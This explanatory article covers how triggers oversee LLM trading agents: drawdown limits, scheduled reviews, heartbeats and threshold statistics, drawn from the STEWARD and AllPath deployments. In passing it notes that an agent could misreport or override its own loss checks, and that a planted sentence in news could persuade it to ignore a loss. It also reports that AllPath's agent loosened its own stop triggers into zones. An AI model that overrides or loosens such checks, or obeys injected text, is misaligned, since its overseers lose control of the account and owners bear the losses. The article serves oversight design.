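# Event-driven and scheduled triggers for overseeing autonomous trading agents

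## What is a trigger, and why oversee an agent with triggers?

An autonomous trading agent is a program that reads market information, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker without waiting for a person. Most agents built recently run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, so they can read news and company filings as well as prices. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that causes a fixed response when it is met. For example, if the account falls 10% below its highest value, the agent stops buying. Triggers are much older than LLMs. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep falls, and brokers block orders above a certain size. Triggers matter more for an agent than for older trading software because an agent can choose, and sometimes rewrite, its own strategy.

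### What an agent does in a day

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a working day of STEWARD, a system that trades US shares and exchange-traded funds through nine LLM agents with different jobs. In the morning, four of them read news feeds, company filings, economic statistics and price data. A Portfolio Manager agent turns their reports into target positions. Ordinary code then converts the targets into orders and rejects any that break fixed limits, and a Risk Manager agent can refuse or shrink the rest. At midday and near the close, the system reviews its holdings and may only sell. Every 30 minutes, code with no LLM checks whether the account has lost 3% on the day. In the evening, the system grades its own trades, and at the end of each quarter it proposes changes to its own instructions. Over 102 trading days, this came to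 1,632 model calls and 492 orders, or about 16 calls and 5 orders a day.

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a smaller system of the same name, a personal agent for a single operator. Each strategy is a readable text file that gives a reason for holding a share and a few rules, such as selling everything if the price drops below $170. Code compares the rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. The operator can chat with the agent, and a nightly review session goes over the day and proposes changes to the rules.

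These two are the best-documented deployments of trading agents so far, but the evidence from both calls for the same caution because the people who built the systems also wrote the reports, both in October 2026. Feng and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and University College London, ran STEWARD from 8 April to 10 September 2026, in a single configuration and a mostly rising market. Zhang's data cover seven and a half weeks, from 11 August to 2 October. Zhang, an independent researcher, wrote the paper with Meng Li and is also the operator whose approvals it analyses.

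Both systems traded in paper accounts, which are brokerage accounts that use real prices and simulated money (STEWARD's held $100,000). A simulated order cannot move the price against the person placing it, and nobody loses savings when it goes wrong. Zhang concedes that someone with real money at stake might supervise more vigilantly, or more anxiously. The two deployments are therefore of little use for judging returns, but they are useful for learning which rules the builders wrote, which ones fired and what broke.

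### Why not approve every order?

A conscientious person could approve or reject five orders a day by hand, but one difficulty is knowing which to approve. An approver who sees only "buy $8,000 of Nvidia" has little to go on, and reading the sixteen model outputs behind a day's orders is a good part of a job.

Timing is a bigger problem. When AllPath's nightly review needed human approval for changes to its rules, the median wait was 8.8 hours, longer than the 6.5-hour US trading day. That figure comes from six proposals, most of which arrived after the close, so sleep explains some of the delay, and an approver would presumably answer faster for an order in the middle of the day. But even a one-hour delay can be too long for a sale meant to limit a loss.

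In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden called reliance on a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She spoke of more sophisticated governance and accountability and raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches, but did not name triggers on individual accounts as the substitute. The separate argument for account-level triggers is that they require a person's attention only when something goes outside its bounds or a scheduled date arrives.

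Breeden also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. She cited *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, based on discussions with its member firms. The firms described AI that interacts with the market as a component of larger trading systems that human traders supervise. They said the caps on price, order size and position are separate from the AI. These are the firms' own accounts, but they are consistent with how regulators already require them to run automated trading.

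Robinhood, a US broker, began letting retail customers connect their own agents in May 2026. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the number above 150,000 by September. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) promised customers that they could disable an agent instantly. But Robinhood warns on its help page *Trading with your agent* that agents "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. According to Finder, trade approval is on by default for the agents that Robinhood itself offers in its app.

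In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 agent systems for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, and found that 17 can trade with no mandatory human step. That count covers only what the systems permit, and customers may well be more careful than their software requires. Still, the people whose agents have the least supervision have no risk department to fall back on.

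### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has five parts: the signal that someone measures, the condition on that signal, the response, the person who may override it, and the way it is re-armed, meaning made ready to fire again. Here they are in one plain rule:

> Every 30 minutes while the market is open, code outside the agent compares the account's value with its highest value so far. If the account is 10% or more below that high, the agent may not open new positions. Only the risk manager may override this, and must write down why. After reviewing the loss, the risk manager re-arms the rule by hand and measures the next 10% drop from the account's value that day.

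The phrase "outside the agent" matters because an agent that measures its own losses can get them wrong, and an agent that can override its own trigger effectively has none. The last sentence of the rule is needed because, if the risk manager simply switched the rule back on, the account would still be 10% below its old high and the rule would fire again at the next check. Measuring losses from a new starting point prevents this but allows larger total losses. An account that triggers the rule twice has lost 19%, since 90% of 90% is 81%. Whoever writes the re-arming clause therefore also decides how much the account can lose in total.

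*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind for LLM agents in general. Its opening example is a rule for money transfers, with one line each for the event (the agent is about to transfer money), the check (the recipient is not a family member) and the enforcement (ask the user to confirm). A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or make the LLM re-examine its plan. AgentSpec uses "trigger" for the event alone, which is narrower than the usual sense in trading.

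| Part | Plain rule | AgentSpec | AllPath strategy file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Account value, every 30 minutes | `trigger`: an event, such as a transfer | Price or profit, every 15 to 60 minutes |
| Condition | 10% below the highest value | `check` | `condition` |
| Response | No new positions | `enforce` | `action` |
| Override | Risk manager, in writing | No field | No field; `authorization` sets whether a person must confirm first |
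| Re-arming | By hand, after review | No field | `state`: a fired rule stays off until a person re-arms it |

The two empty cells under AgentSpec are reasonable for its own example. The transfer rule checks each transfer separately, so it is always armed, and the user's answer applies only to that transfer. But a pause on trading lasts, so somebody has to be able to end it. Wang and colleagues tested the language on code execution, household robots and self-driving cars, where stopping one bad action is most of what is needed. Anyone using the format for a trading account would have to add the two missing fields.

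Research on trading agents seldom covers the first three in detail. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, found that papers often mention safety mechanisms such as drawdown triggers and kill switches, but that how they work is "rarely specified at reproducible detail", though newer papers have begun to fill the gap. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs and found that none describes a halt that works without the model. None of the 7 with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Both findings concern published research, and a bank's trading desk may have excellent triggers that it never publishes. Outsiders therefore have few places to see a complete, working set of rules, which is why two paper accounts matter so much.

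### Event-driven and scheduled triggers

An event-driven trigger fires when something happens, such as a price fall. A scheduled trigger fires at a set time, whatever has happened. An event-driven trigger can still rely on a clock. For example, STEWARD's loss check runs every half hour, but it is event-driven because it has no effect unless the account has lost 3%. A fall that begins just after one check can therefore continue for up to 30 minutes before the next.

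Xia and colleagues divide news in the same way, separating calendar events, such as a company's earnings date, from shocks whose timing can't be known in advance. A rule that trims positions the evening before a central bank announcement is scheduled, while a rule that trims them because prices have jumped after the announcement is event-driven. The event-driven rule needs a signal that the system can observe at that moment, such as a spike in volatility.

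Four conditions cover most of what people want triggers to catch. A market shock is a change in price, volatility or liquidity (how easily one can trade without moving the price) far outside the recent range. A limit breach occurs when the account exceeds a set limit, for instance by losing too much or holding too much of one stock. A compliance violation occurs when the agent breaks the law or the account's mandate, for instance by buying a security the client has forbidden. These three are event-driven. The fourth, a performance review, is scheduled, with a person or program checking at the end of the night, month or quarter whether the agent is still doing its job.

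Responses to a trigger fall into three groups. In a pause, the agent keeps its existing positions but may not open new ones. Emergency handling is for when waiting is dangerous. It may mean a kill switch, which immediately cancels all open orders and stops new ones, or liquidation, which sells all positions at once. Strategy revision changes the agent's trading rules or instructions and takes longer. Milder measures include demotion, which reduces the agent's independence without stopping it. For example, when AllPath's drawdown rule fires, the agent keeps trading, but its nightly changes to its own strategy need human approval again until a person resets the rule.

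The same condition can require different responses. A 10% loss might call for a pause if the whole market has fallen, but a kill switch if the agent is sending the same order repeatedly.

### A $10 million example

Choosing a threshold requires numbers. For example, a $10 million account with a yearly volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 10% should end within $1 million of its expected value in about two years out of three. A volatility of 10% is realistic, since STEWARD's account had a volatility of 9.0% over its 102 days, compared with 12.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

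Now suppose the owner does not know whether the agent running the account is skilled or unskilled. The skilled agent has an expected return of 10% a year above cash, and the unskilled agent has an expected return of 0% above cash. The usual measure of the difference is the Sharpe ratio, which is the yearly return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash earns) divided by yearly volatility. At 10% volatility, the skilled agent's ratio is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, which is strong if sustained for years, while the unskilled agent's is 0.

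If each day's return is independent of the last, expected gains grow in proportion to time, while volatility grows only with the square root of time. With 252 trading days in a year, an annual volatility of 10% means a daily volatility of 10% ÷ √252, or 0.63%.

| Period | Typical swing (one standard deviation) | Skilled agent's expected gain above cash | Unskilled agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $63,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
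| One month | $289,000 | $83,000 | $0 |
| One year | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Skill is therefore worth $4,000 a day in an account that routinely gains or loses fifteen times as much. If returns are normally distributed, the skilled agent still does worse than cash in about one year in six, and the unskilled agent beats cash in half of all years.

Drawdown, the quantity in the plain rule above, is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far:

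drawdown = 1 − (value now ÷ highest value so far)

If a $10 million account climbs to $10.6 million and then falls to $10.07 million, its drawdown is 5%, although the owner is still $70,000 ahead. A drawdown trigger can therefore fire on an account that is in profit.

The two agents can be used to measure how good a trigger is. Stopping the skilled agent after a run of bad luck is a false alarm. If the unskilled agent has replaced a skilled one, perhaps because a strategy has stopped working, the detection delay is the time until the trigger catches it. Tightening the rule from 10% to 5% would catch the unskilled agent sooner but also stop the skilled one more often.

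## When should a system watch for events, and when should it check on a schedule?

Control theory, the study of how to keep a process near a target, has an exact answer for one simple case. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares correcting a randomly drifting quantity at fixed intervals with correcting it whenever it strays a set distance from its target. For the same average number of corrections, the mean squared deviation is one third as large when corrections are triggered by distance.

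In a trading account, the quantity could be the gap between what the account holds and what it should hold. Price moves widen or narrow the gap, and a rebalancing trade closes it. Each trade costs money, so the owner wants to keep the gap small with few trades.

### Why a threshold beats a timer

Suppose the gap starts at zero and its variance grows by one unit a day, reaching t after t days. If the owner closes the gap every h days, the mean squared gap is the average of t between 0 and h, which is h/2.

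Now suppose the owner closes the gap whenever it reaches d in either direction. The squared gap grows by one unit a day on average and equals d² at each trade, so trades come d² days apart on average. Setting d² = h gives the same number of trades as before. Each trade returns the gap to zero, so the gap spends most of its time near zero and very little near d. The gap x has a triangular probability density, (d − |x|)/d², with mean square d²/6. With d² = h, this is h/6, a third of h/2.

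For example, suppose the gap moves by $20,000 on a typical day. Closing it every five trading days leaves a typical (root-mean-square) gap of $32,000. Closing it whenever it reaches $45,000 also takes one trade every five days on average, but leaves a typical gap of $18,000. The schedule makes unnecessary trades in weeks when little has happened and acts too late in volatile weeks.

The proof assumes that the gap is measured continuously and perfectly, that it never jumps, and that corrections work instantly. It also counts only the corrections, not the measurements. This is reasonable for an account where code can read prices for almost nothing, while trades and LLM calls cost money and human attention is limited. Åström and Bernhardsson also found that the advantage remains when a timer checks the threshold, if the time between checks is much shorter than the average time between corrections.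 Half-hourly checks with one correction a week easily meet that condition.

Later work has extended the result. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) found the same ranking for a class of second-order systems, whose state takes two variables to describe instead of one. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* added a minimum time between corrections, which any real implementation needs, and still found that event-based control could beat periodic control. In a trading account, a minimum time keeps a trigger from firing repeatedly while a price hovers around the threshold.

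The theory covers only gaps that a correction can close. A rebalancing trade restores the right holdings, but no intervention restores money the account has lost. The result is therefore a good argument for event-driven triggers on position sizes, cash and market exposure, but it doesn't address how to discover that an agent has no skill.

### How far an account can move between checks

Most event-driven triggers in trading agents run on a timer, including STEWARD's loss check and AllPath's rules. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents that follow markets and news over weeks of replayed history, gives an example of an LLM using the same design in a trigger it wrote itself. To watch a market on US interest-rate cuts, the LLM's program polls a news index every 30 minutes and wakes the LLM only if a new headline matches a list of keywords.

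The $10 million example account has a typical daily move of $63,000. A 6.5-hour trading day contains 13 half-hours, so the account's typical move during a half-hour wait is $63,000 ÷ √13, or about $17,000. The table assumes that price moves are spread evenly over the day and follow a normal distribution. The "bad" columns give the loss that the account would exceed in one interval out of a hundred.

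| Time between checks | Typical move, normal day | Bad fall, normal day | Typical move, five times normal volatility | Bad fall, five times normal volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $12,000 | $29,000 | $62,000 | $144,000 |
| 30 minutes | $17,000 | $41,000 | $87,000 | $203,000 |
| 60 minutes | $25,000 | $57,000 | $124,000 | $287,000 |

STEWARD's 3% daily limit would be $300,000 on this account. On a normal day, the account would have to fall almost five standard deviations to reach it, so the time between checks hardly matters. At five times normal volatility, the account would touch a 3% loss on about one day in three. Half-hourly checks would detect the loss on only about one day in four, because the account sometimes recovers before the next check. When a check detects the loss, it averages about $350,000.

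Checking more often shrinks these figures only slowly, since halving the interval reduces the typical move by about 30%. It doesn't reduce the loss from a sudden price jump. Suppose one stock makes up 20% of the account, the most STEWARD allows, and it falls 30% at once on bad news. The account loses 6%, or $600,000, whether the code checks every half-hour or every second. The same can happen overnight, when the market is closed for 17.5 hours and prices can reopen far from where they closed. Only holding a smaller position beforehand limits these losses.

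Some triggers respond to events instead of the timer. Both systems check an order against their limits when the agent submits it, so a forbidden order can't do damage for half an hour before a check catches it. STEWARD also checks the daily loss again before any purchase. As soon as a purchase fills, it places a stop order with the broker, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, which stays in force between checks. These stops closed 132 of the 438 completed trades that Feng and colleagues counted in the STEWARD deployment. But a stop order covers only one holding, so code still has to calculate the whole account's loss, which STEWARD does on the timer.

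Delays also occur after an event is detected. AllPath queues some orders for its operator's approval, which takes roughly 20 to 120 minutes according to the agent's notes. In one case, a rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038. To compensate, the agent treated its triggers as zones extending about 1% on either side, which is sensible for taking profits but risky for limiting losses.

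### What runs when in STEWARD and AllPath

STEWARD divides the day into six sessions, counting the half-hourly loss check as one, and adds a review at the end of each quarter. Each of its LLM sessions runs at most once in its window. AllPath has a simpler schedule. Times are US Eastern.

| System | When | What runs | LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEWARD | 08:00–09:15 | Analysis of newly filed company reports | Yes |
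| STEWARD | 09:30–12:00 | Research, decisions and orders; the only session that may buy | Yes |
| STEWARD | 09:30–16:00, every 30 minutes | Check for a 3% daily loss | No |
| STEWARD | 13:00–14:30 | Patient review of holdings; may only sell | Yes |
| STEWARD | 15:30–16:00 | Review of holdings that acts on firm exit conditions; may only sell | Yes |
| STEWARD | 20:00–22:00 | Matching of records with the broker; grading of trades and forecasts | Yes |
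| STEWARD | Last trading day of the quarter | Review of 90 days; proposed changes to instructions | Yes |
| AllPath | Market hours, every 15 to 60 minutes | Comparison of each strategy's rules with live prices | No |
| AllPath | Nightly, after the close | Account summary, tidying of the agent's memory, review session | Yes |

STEWARD's LLM sessions all run on a schedule. If a company announces a fraud at 12:30, no LLM processes the news until the early-afternoon session, although the stop order and the loss check protect the account in the meantime.

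Both systems keep the frequent checks in plain code, partly for speed. STEWARD's morning session takes a median of ten minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that TradingAgents, a widely used research framework, takes more than four minutes to make a decision, compared with about one second for ordinary intraday trading. At five times normal volatility, the example account would typically move another $50,000 in ten more minutes.

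When an LLM call fails, STEWARD retries it up to seven times, with growing waits, before it switches to a second vendor. A loss check should not depend on a call that can be delayed this way. Zhang adds that code cannot be persuaded to ignore a rule. An LLM reads news and web pages, and a planted sentence might persuade it that today's loss is harmless.

These are good reasons, but the deployments barely test them. STEWARD's circuit breaker never had to sell anything, and AllPath's drawdown trigger never fired, so neither deployment shows whether 30 minutes is short enough.

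### Experiments on when to call the LLM

If plain code watches the market, it can also determine when to call an LLM. The clearest benefit is lower cost. *The Agent Board* (2026) simulated an agent waiting 24 hours for a remote job to finish. The agent used 152,025 tokens (the units of text that LLM providers charge for) when it kept polling, but about 920 when an event woke it after the job finished. A plain script that called the agent once cost even less.

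Cheap LLM calls are no use if they come at the wrong moments. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) compares ways of timing these calls, using simulated data on jet engines wearing out. Calls at regular or random times, on 5% of the time steps, caught almost none of the critical moments. The best adaptive trigger missed only 3.2% of them while calling the LLM on 8.9% of steps. It made more calls, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Badly tuned triggers also did poorly. A basic threshold rule missed about 80% of critical moments while calling on 20% of steps. The choice of signal mattered most. To keep misses below 5%, a trigger based on how far the engine had departed from normal behavior had to call on 6.2% of steps, while one that combined this measure with the model's uncertainty had to call on 25%.

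Results on health data are more mixed. *HiMe* (2026) planted anomalies in records from wearable devices and compared triggers written by the LLM with a fixed schedule. Triggers used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens. They found more of the anomalies than the schedule did with the two smaller LLMs (89% against 69% in one case), but fewer with the two larger ones (52% against 58%, and 43% against 57%). The trigger percentages count only cases where the trigger fired, so they overstate how well triggers did. A capable LLM that checks regularly may notice things that a trigger's author did not think of.

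LLMs look worse than a small specialized model at deciding when to act. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) measured how well models rank moments for acting above moments for staying quiet. Three LLM versions scored between 0.485 and 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The specialized model ranked the moments better and took 11 milliseconds per event, compared with 40 to 3,927 for the LLMs.

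None of that evidence comes from markets. The best financial evidence is in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that averages an LLM's score of the economy with one from an ordinary formula. The system then holds 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the account in cash, using fixed cut-offs for the average. The paper examines when the LLM's involvement changed the portfolio, using 119 trading dates.

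Obvious events were a poor guide to when the LLM would change the allocation. On days with a Federal Reserve decision, a major economic release or earnings from a company in the portfolio, the LLM moved the allocation by an average of 2.2 percentage points. On other days it moved it by 1.7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.32). Adding volatility spikes and days of heavy news to the list removed the difference. The distance between the formula's score and the nearest cut-off was a better guide. On the 66 dates when the score was closest to a cut-off, the average change was 3.2 points, and on the other 53 it was 0.2. A rule fitted on the first 60 dates would have called the LLM on 68% of the later dates and captured 98% of the later changes.

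This reconstruction measures whether the LLM would have changed the portfolio, not whether the change would have made money. The saving is also trivial, because each analyst call costs about 1.4 cents. The principle may be more useful for deciding when to ask for human attention. A system should ask a person when the answer could change a decision, which is not always when the headlines are most dramatic.

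News triggers have another weakness. The benchmark *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that agents picked the right kind of news but too late to profit. Bad headlines did not make them sell, and selling would not have helped, so it advises against any rule that sells on bad news.

The broader evidence on speed is mixed. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), agents' results worsened as the test delayed their positions by more days. Jia and colleagues found that using each assessment one session late raised simulated returns, though they warn against concluding that delay helps. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for portfolio agents, supports rebalancing on a calendar, at a threshold or at the agent's discretion. Comparing these could have answered part of the question, but the published runs use only the calendar. None of these experiments runs the same trading agent with both event-driven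 and scheduled triggers in a live market.

### What only a schedule catches

An event-driven trigger catches only the conditions its author specified. Suppose the example account loses 0.1% a day, or $10,000. That is a sixth of its typical daily swing, so a 3% daily loss limit will almost never fire, yet the account will be down about 6% after a quarter. A drawdown limit would eventually fire, but no loss limit can detect an agent that makes money too slowly. STEWARD gained 5.0% over its 102 days while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.4%, and the shortfall came up in its quarterly review.

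Scheduled reviews also give someone a chance to find faults that no trigger condition covers. AllPath's operator discovered by hand that four strategies had gone unmonitored for days. A review might miss such a fault, but it at least means someone looks at the records on a known date.

The hardest fault for an event-driven trigger to detect is its own failure, because a crashed program sends no alarms and looks from outside exactly like one with nothing to report. The standard remedy is a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends after every check. A separate program raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive on time. That program needs its own machine and its own way of reaching a person, or one power cut will stop both programs. It must also be set up with the market's opening hours.

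Waiting longer before raising an alarm about a missing signal reduces false alarms but delays detection. Half-hourly checks produce about 3,280 signals a year. If 1% of them go missing for harmless reasons, such as a brief network fault, an alarm on every missing signal causes about 33 false alarms a year. Waiting for two missing signals in a row cuts that to about one every three years if the faults are independent, and somewhat more in practice because network faults cluster. It also adds another half-hour without protection.

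AllPath does part of this by showing on its screens how many minutes ago the monitor last ran, or that monitoring has paused because the market is closed. That helps an operator who is looking at the screen, but it does not alert one who is asleep. Feng and colleagues list eleven kinds of failure in STEWARD and the response to each, but the list does not include a loss check that has stopped running. If that happened, the stop orders at the broker would still protect individual holdings, but the 3% limit on the whole account would not be enforced until somebody noticed.

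Some agent software uses "heartbeat" for a different safeguard, a slow timer that wakes the agent in case the expected event never arrives. A tool description in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) recommends such a timer as a fallback when another signal normally wakes the agent. The timer protects against a lost notification, but if the agent's process has died, the timer may have died with it, and only an outside program can detect the failure.

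## How can a system tell a market shock from an ordinary move?

Before code can detect a market shock, someone has to choose a quantity to measure and decide how far outside its recent range counts as a shock. A threshold low enough to catch shocks quickly also fires on ordinary bad days.

### Which signals react early, and which late

The simplest signal is the price change over a set window, such as the account's loss since yesterday's close. It reacts at once to a sudden fall but can miss a slow one. The length of the window matters as much as the size of the fall. The $10 million example account typically moves $17,000 in half an hour and $63,000 in a day, so a $70,000 loss is a four-standard-deviation move if it happens in half an hour but ordinary if it takes all day.

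Realised volatility is the volatility of recent returns, usually over the last 20 days or so. Averaging makes it steady but slow to react. A single daily move five times the usual size raises the 20-day figure by only 48%, since (19 + 25) ÷ 20 = 2.2 and √2.2 = 1.48. If volatility triples and stays there, the 20-day figure takes about eight days to double.

Realised volatility is still hard to beat as a predictor of future volatility. Lyu and Lee (2026), in *Scale or speed?*, used daily stock market returns to predict whether the next month's volatility would be low, medium or high. A plain regression on volatility over the last day, week and month scored 56% for the US between 2005 and 2025, against 33% for guessing. No machine-learning classifier reliably did better. But assuming that next month would resemble the last scored almost as well, so little of the regression's accuracy came from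 anticipating a change.

Liquidity signals come from the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts, and depth is the quantity waiting near those prices. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that depth thins before a shock, while volatility and the balance of buy and sell orders change only after it starts. The paper's detector raised no false alarms in 200 simulations but missed 46% of the shocks. The simulations include a build-up before every shock, so they are not evidence that real shocks have one. In one week of Bitcoin data, the detector caught four of five events, on average 38 seconds early. That much warning would help a firm that trades continuously, but not an agent that checks every half-hour.

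Liquidity does not always fall early enough to warn of a shock. American Banker's *Fed flags overheated markets as top stability risk* quotes a Federal Reserve finding that liquidity in US government bonds "initially deteriorated in line with this heightened volatility", meaning at the same time. Normal order-book depth also changes over time. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026), a broker's market report, puts average US order-book depth in April 2026 at 32% below January 2025. A trigger set in January 2025 to fire at a 30% drop would have been firing on an average day in April 2026.

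Correlation measures how closely the account's holdings move together. If an account holds n shares in equal amounts, each with daily volatility s and the same correlation ρ with every other, then

account volatility = s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

The example account holds 20 shares that each move 1.2% a day. At a correlation of 0.24, its usual daily swing is $63,000. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the swing becomes $108,000 although no single share has become more volatile, so a price trigger on individual holdings would miss the change. Correlation is slow to measure because a 20-day estimate for one pair of shares is typically off by about 0.2. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) presents a method that detects changes in volatilities and correlations together as data arrive, with explicit control of the false-alarm probability.

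Most of the price move around a news story has usually happened by the end of publication day. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) studied 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US stocks. They found that the price move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large at the close of publication day as it was 20 trading days later. Some of that early movement was not a response to the news, because journalists also write about moves that have already happened. The study used daily prices, so it cannot show whether a trigger acting within minutes of a headline would still be in time.

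### How high to set the threshold

Suppose a trigger fires when the example account moves more than four standard deviations in a day, up or down, which is $252,000. If returns follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 60 years. Real returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are much more common than the normal distribution predicts. A common stand-in is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility. Under it, the chance of a move larger than k standard deviations is

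1 − (2/π) × [k/(1 + k²) + arctan k]

For k = 4 this is 0.62% of days, or once or twice a year. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The last column gives the average number of trading days before the trigger fires if volatility suddenly triples and stays at that level, with the same fat tails.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Daily move in the example account | False alarms, normal returns | False alarms, fat-tailed returns | Average wait after volatility triples |
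|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $126,000 | 11 a year | 10 a year | 3 days |
| 3 | $189,000 | One in 18 months | 3.5 a year | 5.5 days |
| 4 | $252,000 | One in 63 years | 1.6 a year | 10 days |
| 5 | $315,000 | One in 6,900 years | One in 15 months | 16 days |
| 6 | $378,000 | One in 2 million years | One in 2 years | 25 days |

Lowering the threshold from four standard deviations to three roughly halves the wait and more than doubles the false alarms. Counting only falls would halve every false-alarm rate and double every wait. A crash of 10% in one day would set off any of these triggers immediately, so the waits matter for shocks that are volatile periods with no single extreme day.

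Here, a "false alarm" means wrongly concluding from a $252,000 loss that the market has changed. The loss is real, but a fat-tailed market routinely produces such days. Large moves also cluster, so an average of 1.6 a year could mean five in one bad quarter and none for the next two years.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Blocking purchases for a day costs the example account at most about $4,000, the skilled agent's expected daily gain. Ten false alarms a year would cost at most about $40,000, or 0.4% of the account, so a threshold of two standard deviations may be acceptable for blocking purchases. The same threshold would be a poor choice for a trigger that sells everything or wakes someone at night.

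### Fixed and volatility-scaled thresholds

A fixed threshold, like those US exchanges use for market-wide halts, stays at the same percentage regardless of market conditions. A scaled threshold is a multiple of recent volatility. The table compares a fixed threshold of a 3% daily loss with a scaled threshold of four times the typical daily move.

| Market | Typical daily move | Scaled threshold | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold in typical moves |
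|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (half the usual volatility) | $31,500 | $126,000 | $300,000 | 9.5 |
| Usual | $63,000 | $252,000 | $300,000 | 4.8 |
| Rough (four times the usual volatility) | $252,000 | $1,008,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 |

In the calm market, a $200,000 loss is more than six times the typical move, but it doesn't trigger the fixed threshold. In the rough market, the fixed threshold fires on roughly one day in nine even if returns are normally distributed, and an owner who gets that many alarms may switch it off. The scaled threshold adjusts to the size of the typical move in each market.

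A trigger that compares each day's move with the previous 20 days fails in a slow crisis. Suppose volatility rises by 10% a week for 15 weeks, to about four times its starting level. Each day's move looks ordinary because the previous 20 days were nearly as volatile. By the end, the account could lose $800,000 in a day, 8% of its value, without setting off the trigger. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. Once the reference period contains only data from after the change, it no longer differs from the present, and a detector that keeps no older evidence may miss the change.

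The usual remedy is to use both a fixed threshold and one scaled to volatility, and to act when either is crossed. This produces more false alarms than either alone, but the fixed threshold still catches large moves when the scaled one has drifted too high. STEWARD bases its stop orders on single holdings on the average true range (ATR), a share's typical daily price swing including overnight gaps, but fixes the daily loss limit for the whole account at 3%. If an agent doesn't supply a stop price, code places the stop two ATRs below the purchase price. It also widens any stop closer than one ATR.

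STEWARD's code also shrinks the position as the stop widens, so that hitting the stop loses at most about 0.5% of the account, or $500 on $100,000. For a $100 share with an ATR of $2, the stop is at $96 and the agent may buy up to 125 shares. If the ATR is $4, the stop is at $92 and the maximum is 62 shares. The loss can still be larger if the price jumps past the stop.

### Detecting a change in volatility

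A threshold on single days ignores runs of fairly bad ones. Change-point detection looks for the moment when the data start to follow a different distribution. The classic live method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence. For volatility it can work like this:

1. Divide the day's move by the usual daily standard deviation and square the result.
2. Subtract 1.85, the value that best separates usual from doubled volatility if returns are normal.
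3. Add the result to the running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds 14.

At the usual volatility the squared move averages 1, so the total tends to fall back to zero. If volatility doubles, the squared move averages 4, and the total climbs by about 2.2 a day and passes 14 in a week or two. A four-standard-deviation trigger would take 22 trading days on average to fire. The CUSUM also fires after four days in a row of 2.5 standard deviations, none of which would set off the single-day trigger. It gives more false alarms than that trigger, because any four-standard-deviation day still sets it off and so do runs of smaller moves. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), which applies CUSUM to a stock's returns, adds that the method also roughly dates the change, which probably came between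 the last time the total was at zero and the alarm.

*CHASM* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, scores detectors by their average time to a false alarm and their average detection delay. Detectors tuned to give few false alarms can be slow to catch changes. Lyu and Lee simulated daily returns that switched between volatilities of roughly 14%, 28% and 41% a year, and tuned several detectors to one false alarm per 1,000 trading days, or about four years. CUSUM did best, but it caught only 22.8% of changes within 100 days, compared with about 10% for a detector firing at random at the same false-alarm rate. The changes were hard to detect partly because the simulated volatility took about two months to move halfway to its new level, so a sudden shock should be easier to catch.

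*Change-point analysis* (Lukić and Milošević, 2026) tests the S&P 500's daily moves for changes in size over 1,759 days from 2018 to 2024. Its method compares the days before and after every possible dividing date and keeps the date with the largest difference. It then shuffles the days 1,000 times to check how often chance produces a difference as large. If chance rarely does, the method accepts the change and repeats the search on each side of that date.

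The dates the method found line up with major episodes of market stress, but almost any date in seven years of financial news can be matched to some event. Shuffling also treats days as independent even though volatile days tend to cluster, so some detected changes may be ordinary clusters of volatility. Lukić and Milošević warn that too small a window produces spurious changes and too large a window misses real ones. Because the method uses data from after each change, it is better suited to identifying past shocks, which can then be used to test a live trigger.

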